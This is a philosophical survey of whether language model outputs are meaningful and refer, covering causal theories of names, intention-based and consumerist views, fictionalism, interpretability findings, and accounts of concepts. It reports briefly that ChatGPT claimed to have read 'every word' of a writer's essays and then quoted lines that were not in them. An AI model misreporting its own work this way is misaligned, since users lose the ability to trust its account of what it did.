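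These replies deal with Green's objections, but the claim about design is still too simple. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has an aardvark called Napoleon and asks what he should eat. The chatbot recommends termites for Napoleon, and if the name refers to anything here, it refers to the aardvark. Koch allows for this, saying that a chatbot could inherit a name's reference from a user for the length of a chat. But then the design has to make the model follow whichever use the conversation calls for, rather than always preserve the reference a name had in the training text. The fact that developers trained the model to imitate people isn't enough to show that the design does this.

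Koch also needs to explain why a well-trained parrot doesn't refer to Napoleon. The parrot isn't a free agent in his sense, and its owner trained it to repeat the name faithfully. Perhaps the parrot doesn't refer because it preserves only the sound of the name, while a model uses the name in new sentences about Elba and Waterloo and so preserves much of the way people use it. Koch's argument would then depend on how much of the name's use survives training, which seems a better basis than the absence of free will. Perfect continuity can't be necessary, because human intentions don't guarantee it either. Marco Polo meant to follow local usage when he called the island "Madagascar", but he changed what the name referred to.

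Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that a model's words can refer but denies that training connects them to human chains of communication. In his view, training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it doesn't matter that Kant was expressing propositions. He thinks a model's sentences are true or false because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant ones, just as a thermostat's display can truly state that the temperature is 70.3 degrees although the thermostat intends nothing.

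Wheeler supports his account of training partly with ChatGPT's answers about how it works. Those answers describe token prediction correctly, but they can't settle the philosophical question of whether that process continues a chain of reference. The comparison with counting the word "and" is also unfair to Koch, because counting produces only a number, while training produces a system that goes on using the names. The two accounts would differ over a model that a hobbyist trained out of curiosity, with no intention that it should say anything true. Its "Peano" would have the same history and much the same use as any other model's, so Koch would say that it refers, but Wheeler would no longer have his reason for saying so.

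Training might also matter because it gives a model's internal states a function. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. According to Millière and Buckner, Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model that has learned only from text may acquire such functions when developers adjust it using human ratings, since the ratings apply a standard from outside the text. This argument depends on what raters reward, because a rater who marks down a false answer about Peano is responding to a fact about Peano, while one who rewards a friendly tone is not.

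### Meaning from the language

Jessica Pepp argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that a model's words can have meaning without any intention behind them. Pepp uses an existing distinction between two pictures of meaning. On the subjectivist picture, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them. On the consumerist picture, words already have meanings in the language, and anyone who uses the language gets those meanings along with the words. Pepp thinks human language works in both ways, while a model's language works only in the consumerist way. This makes a model's language different from ours but doesn't make its meaning an illusion.

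The consumerist picture explains why people who look only for intentions will find no meaning in a model's output. It also fits the traveller with the phrasebook, whose sentence about brucellosis got its meaning from the language rather than from her. But she chose to speak, and she was reading from a book in a particular language. The picture still needs an account of what makes a string of letters a use of one language rather than another, and what determines which meaning an ambiguous word has in that use.

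Hattiangadi and Schoubye interpret Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, as defending a kind of derived meaning, like that of a photocopy, which is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. They reply that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning and the photocopier preserved the text. A handwritten copy so careless that it no longer reflected her intentions would lose that meaning. They argue that a model doesn't preserve meaning like a photocopier, because its outputs depend on statistical features of the training text rather than its meaning. They support this with the case of English\*, from which they think a model would learn the same parameters as from English.

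### The case for implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that even speakers who got all their words from others need intentions of their own, because a word's history doesn't determine what it means on a particular occasion. They illustrate this with Sita and the bat in the window, and with examples that don't depend on a word having two unrelated meanings. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," we naturally take "she" to refer to Maya, but if we know that Sita can see at a distance only with her red glasses on, we may take it to refer to Sita. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker means tall for his age, and false if she means tall for a human being. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the speaker's intention determines what she has said, so nothing determines what is said when a model without intentions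 produces such a sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow an exception. Sita might overhear that a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing which kind of bat, and later report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her "bat" then means whatever the original speaker meant. They think people seldom use ambiguous words in this way. But chatbots may do so often, because most of their output answers a question or summarises a document, and an ambiguous word could take its meaning from that question or document. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to admitting this about "tall" when they say that the output is indeterminate only if the model isn't "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt".

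Their conclusion that everything a model prints is meaningless requires an argument that also covers unambiguous words, and they base that argument on dialect. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car's luggage space in British English, and they hold that Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking. The same string of letters could also belong to infinitely many other possible languages, and could mean anything in them. So a speaker always has to pick one set of conventions, even if her words are unambiguous in English.

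It isn't obvious that latching on requires an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that Sita can't mean a car's luggage space by "boot" when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. If the setting can rule out a meaning she intends, perhaps it can sometimes select a meaning when there is no intention. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that ambiguity seems to bring communicative intentions back in, but argues that Gareth Evans's theory of naming practices and Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains meaning by the functions of words, would plausibly not need them. Green makes a similar point about "Aristotle", which can refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Onassis. The name probably refers to the philosopher in a sentence about the four causes, and to the magnate in a sentence about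 Jackie Onassis. If nothing favours either reading, the name is ambiguous, as it sometimes is when people use it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest intentions, and nobody has to vow to follow a convention. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. Deference, as they describe it, doesn't require a wish to follow anyone either. Lucy, their version of Luke, defers to the webpage where she read about Peano because she acquired her concept of Peano from it, can combine that concept with others, and tends to express the resulting thoughts with his name. If she later called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a separate concept for it. Whether a model could meet these conditions therefore depends largely on what goes on inside it.

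### What happens inside a model

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lose necessary information at the very beginning, when software splits the text into often meaningless tokens and gives "bat" the same vector in both of its senses. Names raise the same problem, since millions of people are called Muhammad and a single vector for the name can't identify which of them is meant.

They are right about the starting vector, but later stages of processing, called layers, adjust it to the surrounding words. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Reif et al., 2019) examined the resulting vectors in BERT, an early language model from Google. The vectors for "die" fell into separate clusters for the German article, the verb and the singular of "dice". Identifying a word's sense by comparing its vector with those of labelled examples scored 71.1 out of 100 on a standard test, while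 always choosing the most common sense scored 64.8. BERT's vectors therefore carried information about word senses, although the advantage over the simpler method was small.

BERT could use the words both before and after "die". Today's chatbots mostly process text from left to right, so the vector for "bat" in "A bat is stuck in the window" can reflect an earlier question about flying mammals, but not the words that come after "bat".

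Splitting a word into meaningless pieces also doesn't prevent a model from treating it as a unit. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2025) found that models combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word in their early and middle layers. This happened even when the researchers split up words that the model normally receives whole.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the same kind of network can learn from proteins, brain scans or text. Since it only ever operates on vectors, they conclude that it has no way of knowing whether these encode sentences or "the brain activity of a fish". This shows that the architecture alone doesn't make a network a user of language, but it leaves open what a particular network has learned. Nerve cells all over the brain exchange similar electrical signals, yet people can tell speech from music.

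They also argue from the training objective that if a model has any intentions, it intends to predict tokens. But developers use a training objective to adjust the model, and the states that develop inside the model needn't match that objective. The description also fits today's chatbots poorly, because much of post-training rewards whole answers and has no correct next token to predict.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's comparison between Sita and a model is the easiest to test. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks about the two places, remembers which train connects them, and names it. They say that a model only retrieves information about which tokens occur together and has nothing that corresponds to Sita's beliefs about the places.

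Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked at a similar question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, used it to guess which internal representations had produced an answer, and then altered those representations in the original model to check. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and they found an intermediate representation of Texas, although the word "Texas" was not in the question. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". This looks more like how Sita reaches an answer than like retrieving a familiar string of tokens.

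The same researchers found evidence of planning. They had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, states representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" state, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a state for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". They reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't infer from these examples how often models work this way.

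Another argument is that software usually picks each token partly by chance, so asking the same question twice can produce incompatible answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a stable belief lies behind such answers. Millière and Buckner likewise describe communicative intentions as fairly stable and rationally integrated with a person's other intentions and beliefs. The inconsistency is a good reason to doubt that a model means to assert whatever it happens to print, but a weaker reason to think that its words don't refer. A quiz contestant who tosses a coin to choose between "Paris" and "Lyon" has no belief about the answer, but whichever name she says still refers to a city.

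### Would this be an intention to defer?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, distinguish two things people may mean when they deny that models have intentions. They may mean that a model's language doesn't come from an internal representation of meaning, or that the model doesn't plan ahead to reach a goal. The couplet is evidence of planning, but the plan concerns a word that rhymes, and a person could plan to end a line with "rabbit" in a language she didn't understand. The Texas example is more relevant to reference, because there the internal state functions partly as a thought about Texas would.

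Neither experiment tested for an intention to defer of the kind Kripke described, in which a speaker wants her "Peano" to refer to whoever other people use the name to refer to. A state that represents Texas isn't about how anybody uses the word "Texas". To find this kind of intention to defer in a model, researchers would need to identify a state that represents how other people use a word, and show that changing this state changes how the model uses the word.

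Hattiangadi and Schoubye require less than this. On their account of Lucy, a model would defer in its use of "Texas" if it had acquired a concept of Texas from its training text, could combine it with other concepts, and tended to express the result with the name. The model's internal state for Texas came from training, it combined with something like the idea of a capital city, and changing it changed the model's answer. If that state counts as a concept, the model seems to need nothing else to defer.

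Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the model's set of vectors for Texas is a concept. Any set of vectors, they say, has infinitely many possible interpretations, so calling this one a representation of Texas is our choice. But patterns in Lucy's brain also have infinitely many possible interpretations, and something has to make them about Peano. An externalist will say they are about him partly because their history links them to other people's use of his name. A model's internal states have such a history too. If that isn't enough, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to say what else makes Lucy's states concepts, and the way software splits up words can't be the answer.

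## Can a model's words have meaning if no speaker stands behind them?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about her aching leg, and it prints, "Arthritis can spread to the thigh." Her doctor would say that this is false. But a sentence has to mean something before it can be false, and many philosophers think that words mean something on a given occasion only because somebody means something by them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

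1. The output of chatbots is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions, that is, intentions to get something across to an audience.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

They report that Cappelen and Dever now reject the last claim and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. But someone who thinks chatbots have no intentions can still explain the doctor's reaction. The words may get their meaning from somewhere else, or they may be meaningless and people only treat them as meaningful.

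### Meaning at second hand

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a model's output could have meaning in the way a photocopy does. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare has what they call derivative meaning, which it owes to a text that a person wrote. The copy is about Shakespeare even if the page blew into a malfunctioning photocopier by accident.

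Unlike a photocopier, which repeats whole texts, a language model often prints sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address this difficulty by considering simpler programs, including one that copies single words picked at random from human texts. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole has no meaning, as if the wind had blown sand into that shape, because the way people combine words had no influence on how the program combined these.

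Another program takes a human sentence and replaces the name in it, so that "Shakespeare was born in 1564" becomes "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it seems meaningful. Because the program reliably keeps the original's structure, the new sentence inherits that structure as well as its words.

Lederman and Mahowald think a language model's sentences are meaningful if the model is "causally sensitive" to the intelligibility of its training text. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. A grammatical string can still be nonsense, for example after its nouns and verbs are replaced with other nouns and verbs. As a rough test of causal sensitivity, they ask whether a model would reliably produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text and gibberish if trained on gibberish,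 and language models pass this test.

On this account, the chatbot's sentence means that arthritis can spread to the thigh, which is false. The word "arthritis" gets its reference from people who wrote about arthritis, and the sentence gets its structure from the way people write. A sentence doesn't have to be true to be intelligible, so a model could be very bad at medicine and still produce meaningful sentences about it.

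### Does a model preserve meaning?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye object with a dilemma about whether understanding a string of words requires sharing an interpretation with whoever or whatever produced it. If it doesn't, then any string is intelligible, because a reader can interpret it by the conventions of infinitely many possible languages, and could do the same with an ant's trail. If it does, then nothing a model prints is intelligible, because the model has no interpretation to share.

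The dilemma leaves out half of the account. Lederman and Mahowald themselves say that marks made by the wind can be intelligible without being meaningful. Intelligibility explains only how words combine into a meaningful sentence. The words get their meanings from the people who used them before, and an ant's trail has no such history.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also base an argument on their imaginary community, whose language, English\*, looks like English but has different meanings. A model would plausibly learn the same thing from either language, so they conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility rather than to intelligibility itself.

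But a photocopier would also treat pages from the two communities the same way, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are usually meaningful. If a photocopier can preserve meaning while responding only to marks on paper, the imaginary community doesn't show that a model can't preserve meaning without being sensitive to it. The example shows only that identical output could mean different things in different communities, as the sentence about the thigh would in Burge's two communities.

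The photocopier comparison is weaker for new sentences. Rachel Carson meant every sentence of *Silent Spring*, but perhaps nobody ever meant the chatbot's sentence about the thigh. Lederman and Mahowald have to say that a sentence can inherit its structure from other sentences that people did mean. The name-swapping program makes this plausible, but it is unclear how much structure a program has to preserve. They doubt, for example, that longer sentences are meaningful when a program chooses each word based only on the word before it. If such a program prints "Shakespeare wrote plays", "Shakespeare" is linked to "plays" only through "wrote". They don't say how much stronger the link would have to be for the sentence to be meaningful.

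### New names

Lederman and Mahowald raise a further difficulty for the view that all of a model's meaning is derivative. They asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4) to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be about Robespierre. But if the name is new, as the task required, nobody in the training text had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and then names the things in it, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

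They consider whether the intentions of various people could supply the reference:

- **People who rate answers in post-training.** Models that haven't had this training can probably do the task too.
- **The developers.** Two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred to anyone.
- **The user who wrote the request.** A program that generates requests at random might produce the same one by chance.
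- **The readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but worry that it makes meaning too easy to come by. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and occurred only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn something from it, but the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

The new names would be easy to explain if models had beliefs and intentions of their own. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the view that new names don't refer, though most of a model's other words do.

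A simpler explanation may be that the name refers to whoever fits the description in the rest of the passage. The other words, such as "Committee of Public Safety", do have a history, and together they describe Robespierre. Inherited words can also describe new things. If a model draws two trees and prints "the tree on the left", the phrase refers to a tree that nobody has described before.

Normally somebody also has to decide that a new name will stand for the thing described, but Stone and Stojnić deny that this decision determines what the name refers to. They imagine a friend who plays the same game while thinking of Paul Barras, another politician of the French Revolution, but misremembers the history and describes Robespierre. They judge that the friend's text is about Robespierre, though one could also say that the friend was talking about Barras and got him wrong. When a model writes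 the text, there is no intended person like Barras who could be the referent instead of the one described.

### Following the grammar

Green proposes a simpler condition, based on J. L. Austin's distinction between several things people do when they speak. In a phatic act, someone utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, perhaps without knowing what they mean. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" in Swahili, knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. Like the traveller with the phrasebook, he could say something true, that the dog barks, without knowing what he was saying. If he understood the sentence, he would also perform what Austin called a locutionary act, and if he committed himself to its truth, an illocutionary act, such as claiming that the dog barks. But if dust settled on the floor in the shape of the same sentence, there would be no words, because grammar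 had no influence on where the dust fell.

Language models are very good at grammar, so Green concludes that they perform at least phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. This argument has the advantage of covering words such as "and" and "possibly", which don't name anything. On his view, the chatbot's sentence about the thigh is false, and we can report that the chatbot said, "Arthritis can spread to the thigh." He leaves open whether we can also report that it claimed arthritis can spread to the thigh.

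Koch replies that even a phatic act requires an intention. Austin wrote that the speaker utters words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, which Koch takes to mean that she intends them as words of a particular language. Someone whose cough happens to sound just like "go" hasn't uttered the word. Koch also borrows John Searle's example of an American soldier who tries to convince his Italian captors that he is German by reciting a line of German he doesn't understand. According to Koch, this is a phatic act only if the soldier intends to produce a German sentence. On this view, models can't perform phatic acts if they have no intentions.

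The cough isn't a problem for Green, because the speaker's grasp of grammar played no part in producing it. Koch's better example is "Buguhajorishka", a name he makes up on the spot. If someone happens to have this name, Koch isn't referring to them, however well he knows English grammar. So grammar can't be what connects a name to its bearer.

Two identical models, one trained in each of Burge's communities, would be equally sensitive to grammar, but "arthritis" has different extensions in the two communities. Green therefore needs to explain what makes a model's "arthritis" a word of one community's language and not the other's. The natural explanation is that the model got the word from that community's writing, but that depends on the history that Koch relies on.

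### The designers' purposes

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler says that a model's sentences are true or false because of its designers' purposes, as with a thermostat. He also describes sharing an e-mail account with his son, also named Samuel. When their bank's software sends a message to "SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Wheeler attributes this to a purpose that the bank and its customers share.

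A model's designers also depended on text that people wrote and meant. According to Wheeler, if a duplicate of the model came into existence by accident, without designers or training text, its sentences wouldn't be true or false, even if they looked exactly like the original model's.

On this view, the chatbot's sentence about the thigh is both false and a malfunction, like a thermostat that displays 70 degrees in a freezing room. This helps explain why a user has grounds for complaint. But the designers' purpose can't give the sentence its content. Whether "Arthritis can spread to the thigh" is true depends on what "arthritis" means, so an intention to produce true sentences presupposes that the words already have meanings. Stone and Stojnić point out that for older programs, such as those that turn weather data into forecasts, engineers carefully designed how each sentence would express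 the data; nobody does this for a chatbot.

Wheeler also thinks that ChatGPT treats names rather like descriptions. This may do little harm with famous people, because a model has plenty of information about them. But if a model had no more information about Peano than Luke has, its "Peano" would refer to Gödel.

### Pretending that someone is speaking

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless, but argues that people who find meaning in it may be playing make-believe rather than being deluded. Mallory uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, on which props guide what players imagine. A child who plays with a doll imagines a baby, and a user who reads a chatbot's text imagines a character who is speaking. It doesn't matter how the prop came about. Walton thought we could enjoy a story about three bears even if natural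 cracks in a rock spelled it out.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and he concluded that simple programs could cause delusions in normal people. But she had watched him write the program for months. Mallory argues that if she had believed it was a person, she would presumably have worried about it being switched off at night. She was more likely absorbed in a fiction, like someone who cries at the theatre.

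People can also learn about the real world from make-believe. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can learn that the town of Crotone is on its arch. According to Mallory, the sentence "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri hasn't said anything, but a friend who hears it can still learn when to arrive.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly hold that a model's output has "ersatz meaning", which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Readers have good reason to choose the interpretation that will teach them the most. If a model mentions a bat in answer to a question about flying mammals, for example, they have reason to take "bat" to mean the animal. But on their view, a reader who took the answer to be about sports equipment wouldn't strictly be misunderstanding it, because the output has no meaning of its own.

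On both of these accounts, the chatbot's sentence about the thigh expresses no claim, so it isn't literally false. In the game of make-believe, however, a fictional adviser makes a false claim about a real disease, and a user who believes it will have a false belief about her leg. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a model's mistakes as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. This explains the doctor's reaction well enough.

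It is harder to explain why the doctor's interpretation is better than anyone else's. A user who thinks that "arthritis" covers all rheumatoid ailments might imagine the adviser saying something true. Mallory could answer that the game has rules. Users of a pocket calculator have to read its display as ordinary decimal numerals, and users of a chatbot may have to read its words as their community uses them. But then social externalism applies inside the game, and the community's usage determines what the adviser says about arthritis, whatever a user imagines.

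Mallory argues that people who use chatbots either believe or pretend that they are dealing with an agent, and that pretence is more plausible than delusion on such a scale. A third possibility is that they just read the words, as passengers usually do when an automatic display shows "Platform 4", without believing or imagining that somebody is speaking to them. Mallory rules this out for chatbots because the major theories of meaning imply that their words are meaningless. The case for make-believe therefore depends on those theories being right.

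### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić think those theories are wrong even about people. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. She has said something false, and would lose the point in a quiz, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends the message to a nurse. If the nurse gives a patient a test at four, she can fairly say she was following his instructions.

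Many psycholinguists think that the concept a speaker wants to express activates several related entries in her mental vocabulary, and that the most active entry determines what she says. This is how she can say "rats" instead of "cats". According to Stone and Stojnić, which word she said depends on which entry was selected and on the history that connects her entry to other people's uses of the word. The word then has its conventional meaning, whatever she intended. They think a model selects words in a similar way, and cite the study of BERT's vectors for words such as "die".

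Stone and Stojnić also deny that a speaker's intentions are needed to determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the sentence describes Liz's reaction to the tickling, but to Stanley if it compares what Phil and Liz each did. They think rules of language produce this pattern, because listeners can't override it simply by working out what the speaker probably meant. People find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd because they hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher is the obvious candidate. But if a sentence such as the one about Phil allows two structures, something still has to determine which one the speaker used, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that her intention does.

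On Stone and Stojnić's view, the chatbot has printed an ordinary English sentence that falsely says that arthritis can spread to the thigh. The sentence would still be false if the chatbot had been about to print "hip" and an internal error had produced "thigh" instead. The chatbot only has to conform to the linguistic community's conventions, just as a chess program makes genuine moves without intending to follow the rules of chess. It needn't have meant anything by the sentence, and it needn't belong to the community, although Mandelkern and Linzen's argument requires that it does.

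Stone and Stojnić add that people who criticise chatbots need the output to be meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which ChatGPT said that it had read "every word" of her essays and then quoted lines that weren't in them. A natural objection is that what it said was false. Stone and Stojnić find it cumbersome to say instead that it printed text which readers tend to interpret as false. That is a reason to prefer their view, but not a strong one, since a cumbersome description can still be accurate.

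The slips of the tongue show that a speaker needn't intend to use the word she utters. But the woman who said "rats" did intend to speak English and to say something about a family of animals, and the doctor did intend to write to somebody, so these examples don't show that words can have meaning when nobody intends anything by them.

The chess program is better evidence. Two such programs could play each other with nobody present, and their moves would still be moves in chess. Somebody must have set them up, but that person didn't choose the moves and might not understand them. If printing a sentence is like making one of these moves, then the chatbot's sentence can be a false sentence about arthritis even if nobody has ever claimed that arthritis spreads to the thigh.

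## Does the model itself have the community's concepts?

Even if the word "arthritis" in a chatbot's output refers to arthritis, the chatbot might be unable to think about the disease, just as the traveller with the phrasebook is unable to think about brucellosis. Burge's argument doesn't show that the chatbot can think about arthritis, because it assumes that the patient already has beliefs whose content other people's usage helps determine.

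Anyone who thinks that models have our concepts has to show that a model has states that can be about something, and that the community's usage can determine what those states are about. In 2021 Patrick Butlin argued for both claims, though only for some systems. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text.

### What a system is for

Butlin's main example is a medical chatbot that talks to users about their symptoms, works out a likely diagnosis and recommends what to do. To understand "I have a rash", it would need the concept of a rash. Butlin thinks this means it must be able to represent rashes and to recombine what it represents. Gareth Evans called the second requirement the generality constraint. A thinker who can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to think that her skin is green and that the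 plant is red.

According to Butlin, whether a system can represent rashes depends on what the system is for. A medical chatbot would probably build up a record of each user's symptoms. The quality of its advice would tend to depend on the record's accuracy, so the record would have the function of carrying information about symptoms such as a red patch on the user's calf. GPT-3's function was to produce likely continuations of text, which required information about words. Butlin therefore concluded that it could represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

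GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly, but Butlin didn't accept this as evidence that it represented facts about the world. If it named Richard I as the king before John, it might have represented that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences to that effect are common. Butlin favoured the second explanation, partly because GPT-3 could be expected to repeat common misconceptions. Repeating misconceptions isn't strong evidence for that explanation, since people do it too, and nobody concludes that they represent only sentences.

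Butlin distinguishes the purpose that guided how something was made from the uses people find for it afterwards. For example, a dictionary can hold a door open, but nobody chose its contents for that. In Butlin's view, only the purpose that shaped a system can give its parts something to represent, so even if people also used GPT-3 for tasks that weren't about language, those uses couldn't do this.

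The medical chatbot would probably also meet the generality constraint, because it would have to represent swelling in an ankle, in an abdomen, or anywhere else a user might mention. A system could do this just by registering what each user typed, but Butlin expects a good chatbot to also consider conditions the user hasn't mentioned. If she mentions a rash, for example, it might choose its next question to find out whether she has shingles.

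### A chatbot that has never had a headache

A chatbot that deals only in text has never had a headache or seen a rash, but Butlin uses social externalism to argue that this doesn't prevent it from having the concepts of a headache or a rash. Burge showed that people can have a concept they understand incompletely, and Butlin says that a lack of perception is another kind of incomplete understanding. It is the reverse of the usual human kind, because the chatbot would have excellent textbook knowledge but no experience.

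Philosophers disagree about how people come to share concepts through language, and Butlin argues that a chatbot would count as sharing them on each of the main accounts. If sharing a concept requires deference, a chatbot could be disposed to adjust its use of a word to match other people's. Laura and François Schroeter think that people share a concept when they treat a word and their own thoughts as obviously about the same thing. Butlin acquired a concept this way by learning that there is a kind of architecture called "prairie style", and sees no reason why a chatbot couldn't do the same with "shingles".

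Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan offer a third account, on which a concept is about whatever its owner uses it to keep track of. Other people can serve as instruments for doing this. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can keep track of curlews by listening to a friend who announces them. Similarly, a chatbot could have an internal state that becomes active when users report headaches. One might object that this state tracks reports, not headaches. Butlin has to answer this with the earlier argument about function. The chatbot's job is to help people with headaches, and the reports help it do this only because they usually come from people who have headaches.

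Some philosophers think nobody can have the concept of pain or of red without having had the experience. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned all about colour without leaving a black-and-white room. Derek Ball argued that Mary must have the concept of red, since she shares the English word "red" with everyone else. Butlin adds that even if people who have seen red also have a special concept that Mary lacks, she can still understand the sentence "rashes are typically red". There are also real cases, such as Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but understood English, and Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs who can understand that somebody kicked a penalty.

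These cases show that a person can do without a particular sense or a particular part of the body. But Keller could touch and smell things, and Clark can see people kick, so neither case shows that a thinker could do without all experience, as Butlin's chatbot would have to.

### The main source of the information

Butlin's argument depends on what a system is for. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) put more weight on where its information came from. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that classifies a woman called Lucie as too great a risk for a mortgage. Her bank can show her every calculation, but none of them explains why the output means she is a high risk. Cappelen and Dever think the calculations are the wrong place to look for that explanation, just as a banknote's molecules are the wrong place to look for why it is valuable. Its value depends on what people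 do with it.

Externalist theories explain content by facts outside the system, but philosophers designed them for human beings. Kripke's causal chain, for example, starts when people name something and continues through intentions that SmartCredit doesn't have. Cappelen and Dever propose a "de-anthropocentrized" externalism, which removes the features of these theories that are peculiar to humans but keeps enough to explain why an output has one content and not another.

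In SmartCredit's case, training takes the place of the naming. Programmers label past borrowers as high or low risk, and the training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. This ties the output to the property of being high risk, although some details are unclear. If a programmer mislabels three people as high risk, the training might have tied the output to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of those three people. Cappelen and Dever would settle such questions by choosing the theory that gives the system's users the most knowledge.

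For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from Evans. A speaker's information about a person forms something like a file, and the file is about whoever is its main source, even if much of the information is false. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later a stranger arrives and the old villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first their "Turnip" still refers to the youth. As they see more of the stranger, he gradually becomes the file's main source, and the name comes to refer to him. Cappelen and Dever's principle is that an AI system can refer to something if that thing was the "dominant causal source" of information the system took in during training.

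This may give the wrong answer about Luke. His only substantive information about Peano is that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931, and that information seems to come from Gödel's work. If Gödel is its dominant source, Luke's message is about Gödel and is true. Cappelen and Dever follow Evans in thinking that some information counts more than the rest, so they could give special weight to the link through Peano's name. But then the name's history would mostly determine whom the message is about, as it does for Mandelkern and Linzen.

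The principle also differs from Burge's view. Suppose two communities use "arthritis" differently, but in both, inflamed joints prompted most of what people wrote using the word. If we applied the principle to this word, inflamed joints would be its dominant source in both communities, and it would denote the same disease for models trained in either one. For Burge, the word would mean different things because the communities have different standards for applying it, whatever most often leads people to use it. Cappelen and Dever could accept this, because they think different kinds of expression get their content in different ways, and they offer the principle only for names.

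### Which Muhammad?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply their point about shared names to this principle. If a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", perhaps no one man with that name is the dominant source of the information associated with the vector. Or perhaps a famous boxer is the dominant source, in which case the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

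But only the starting vector is the same for all of them. Later layers adjust it to the surrounding words, so the vector for "Muhammad" in a passage about boxing differs from the one in a letter about a mortgage.

Different vectors may not amount to different files. To have different files, a model would have to keep its information about people apart, much as someone with two friends called Muhammad remembers which of them is a vegetarian. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Jumbly Grindrod cites experiments in which language models could tell what kind of thing a name stood for, such as that "Barbara" is a person and "NHS" an organisation. Telling a person from an organisation is a coarser distinction than telling apart two people with the same name.

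The bank's customer is an easier case. The model gets its information about him from the bank's request, not from training, so he is the dominant source of that information. Similarly, SmartCredit receives Lucie's details only when she applies for her mortgage. Cappelen and Dever therefore need to extend their principle to information that a system receives while in use. This extension might also help with invented names such as "Marion Starlight", which have no source in the training text.

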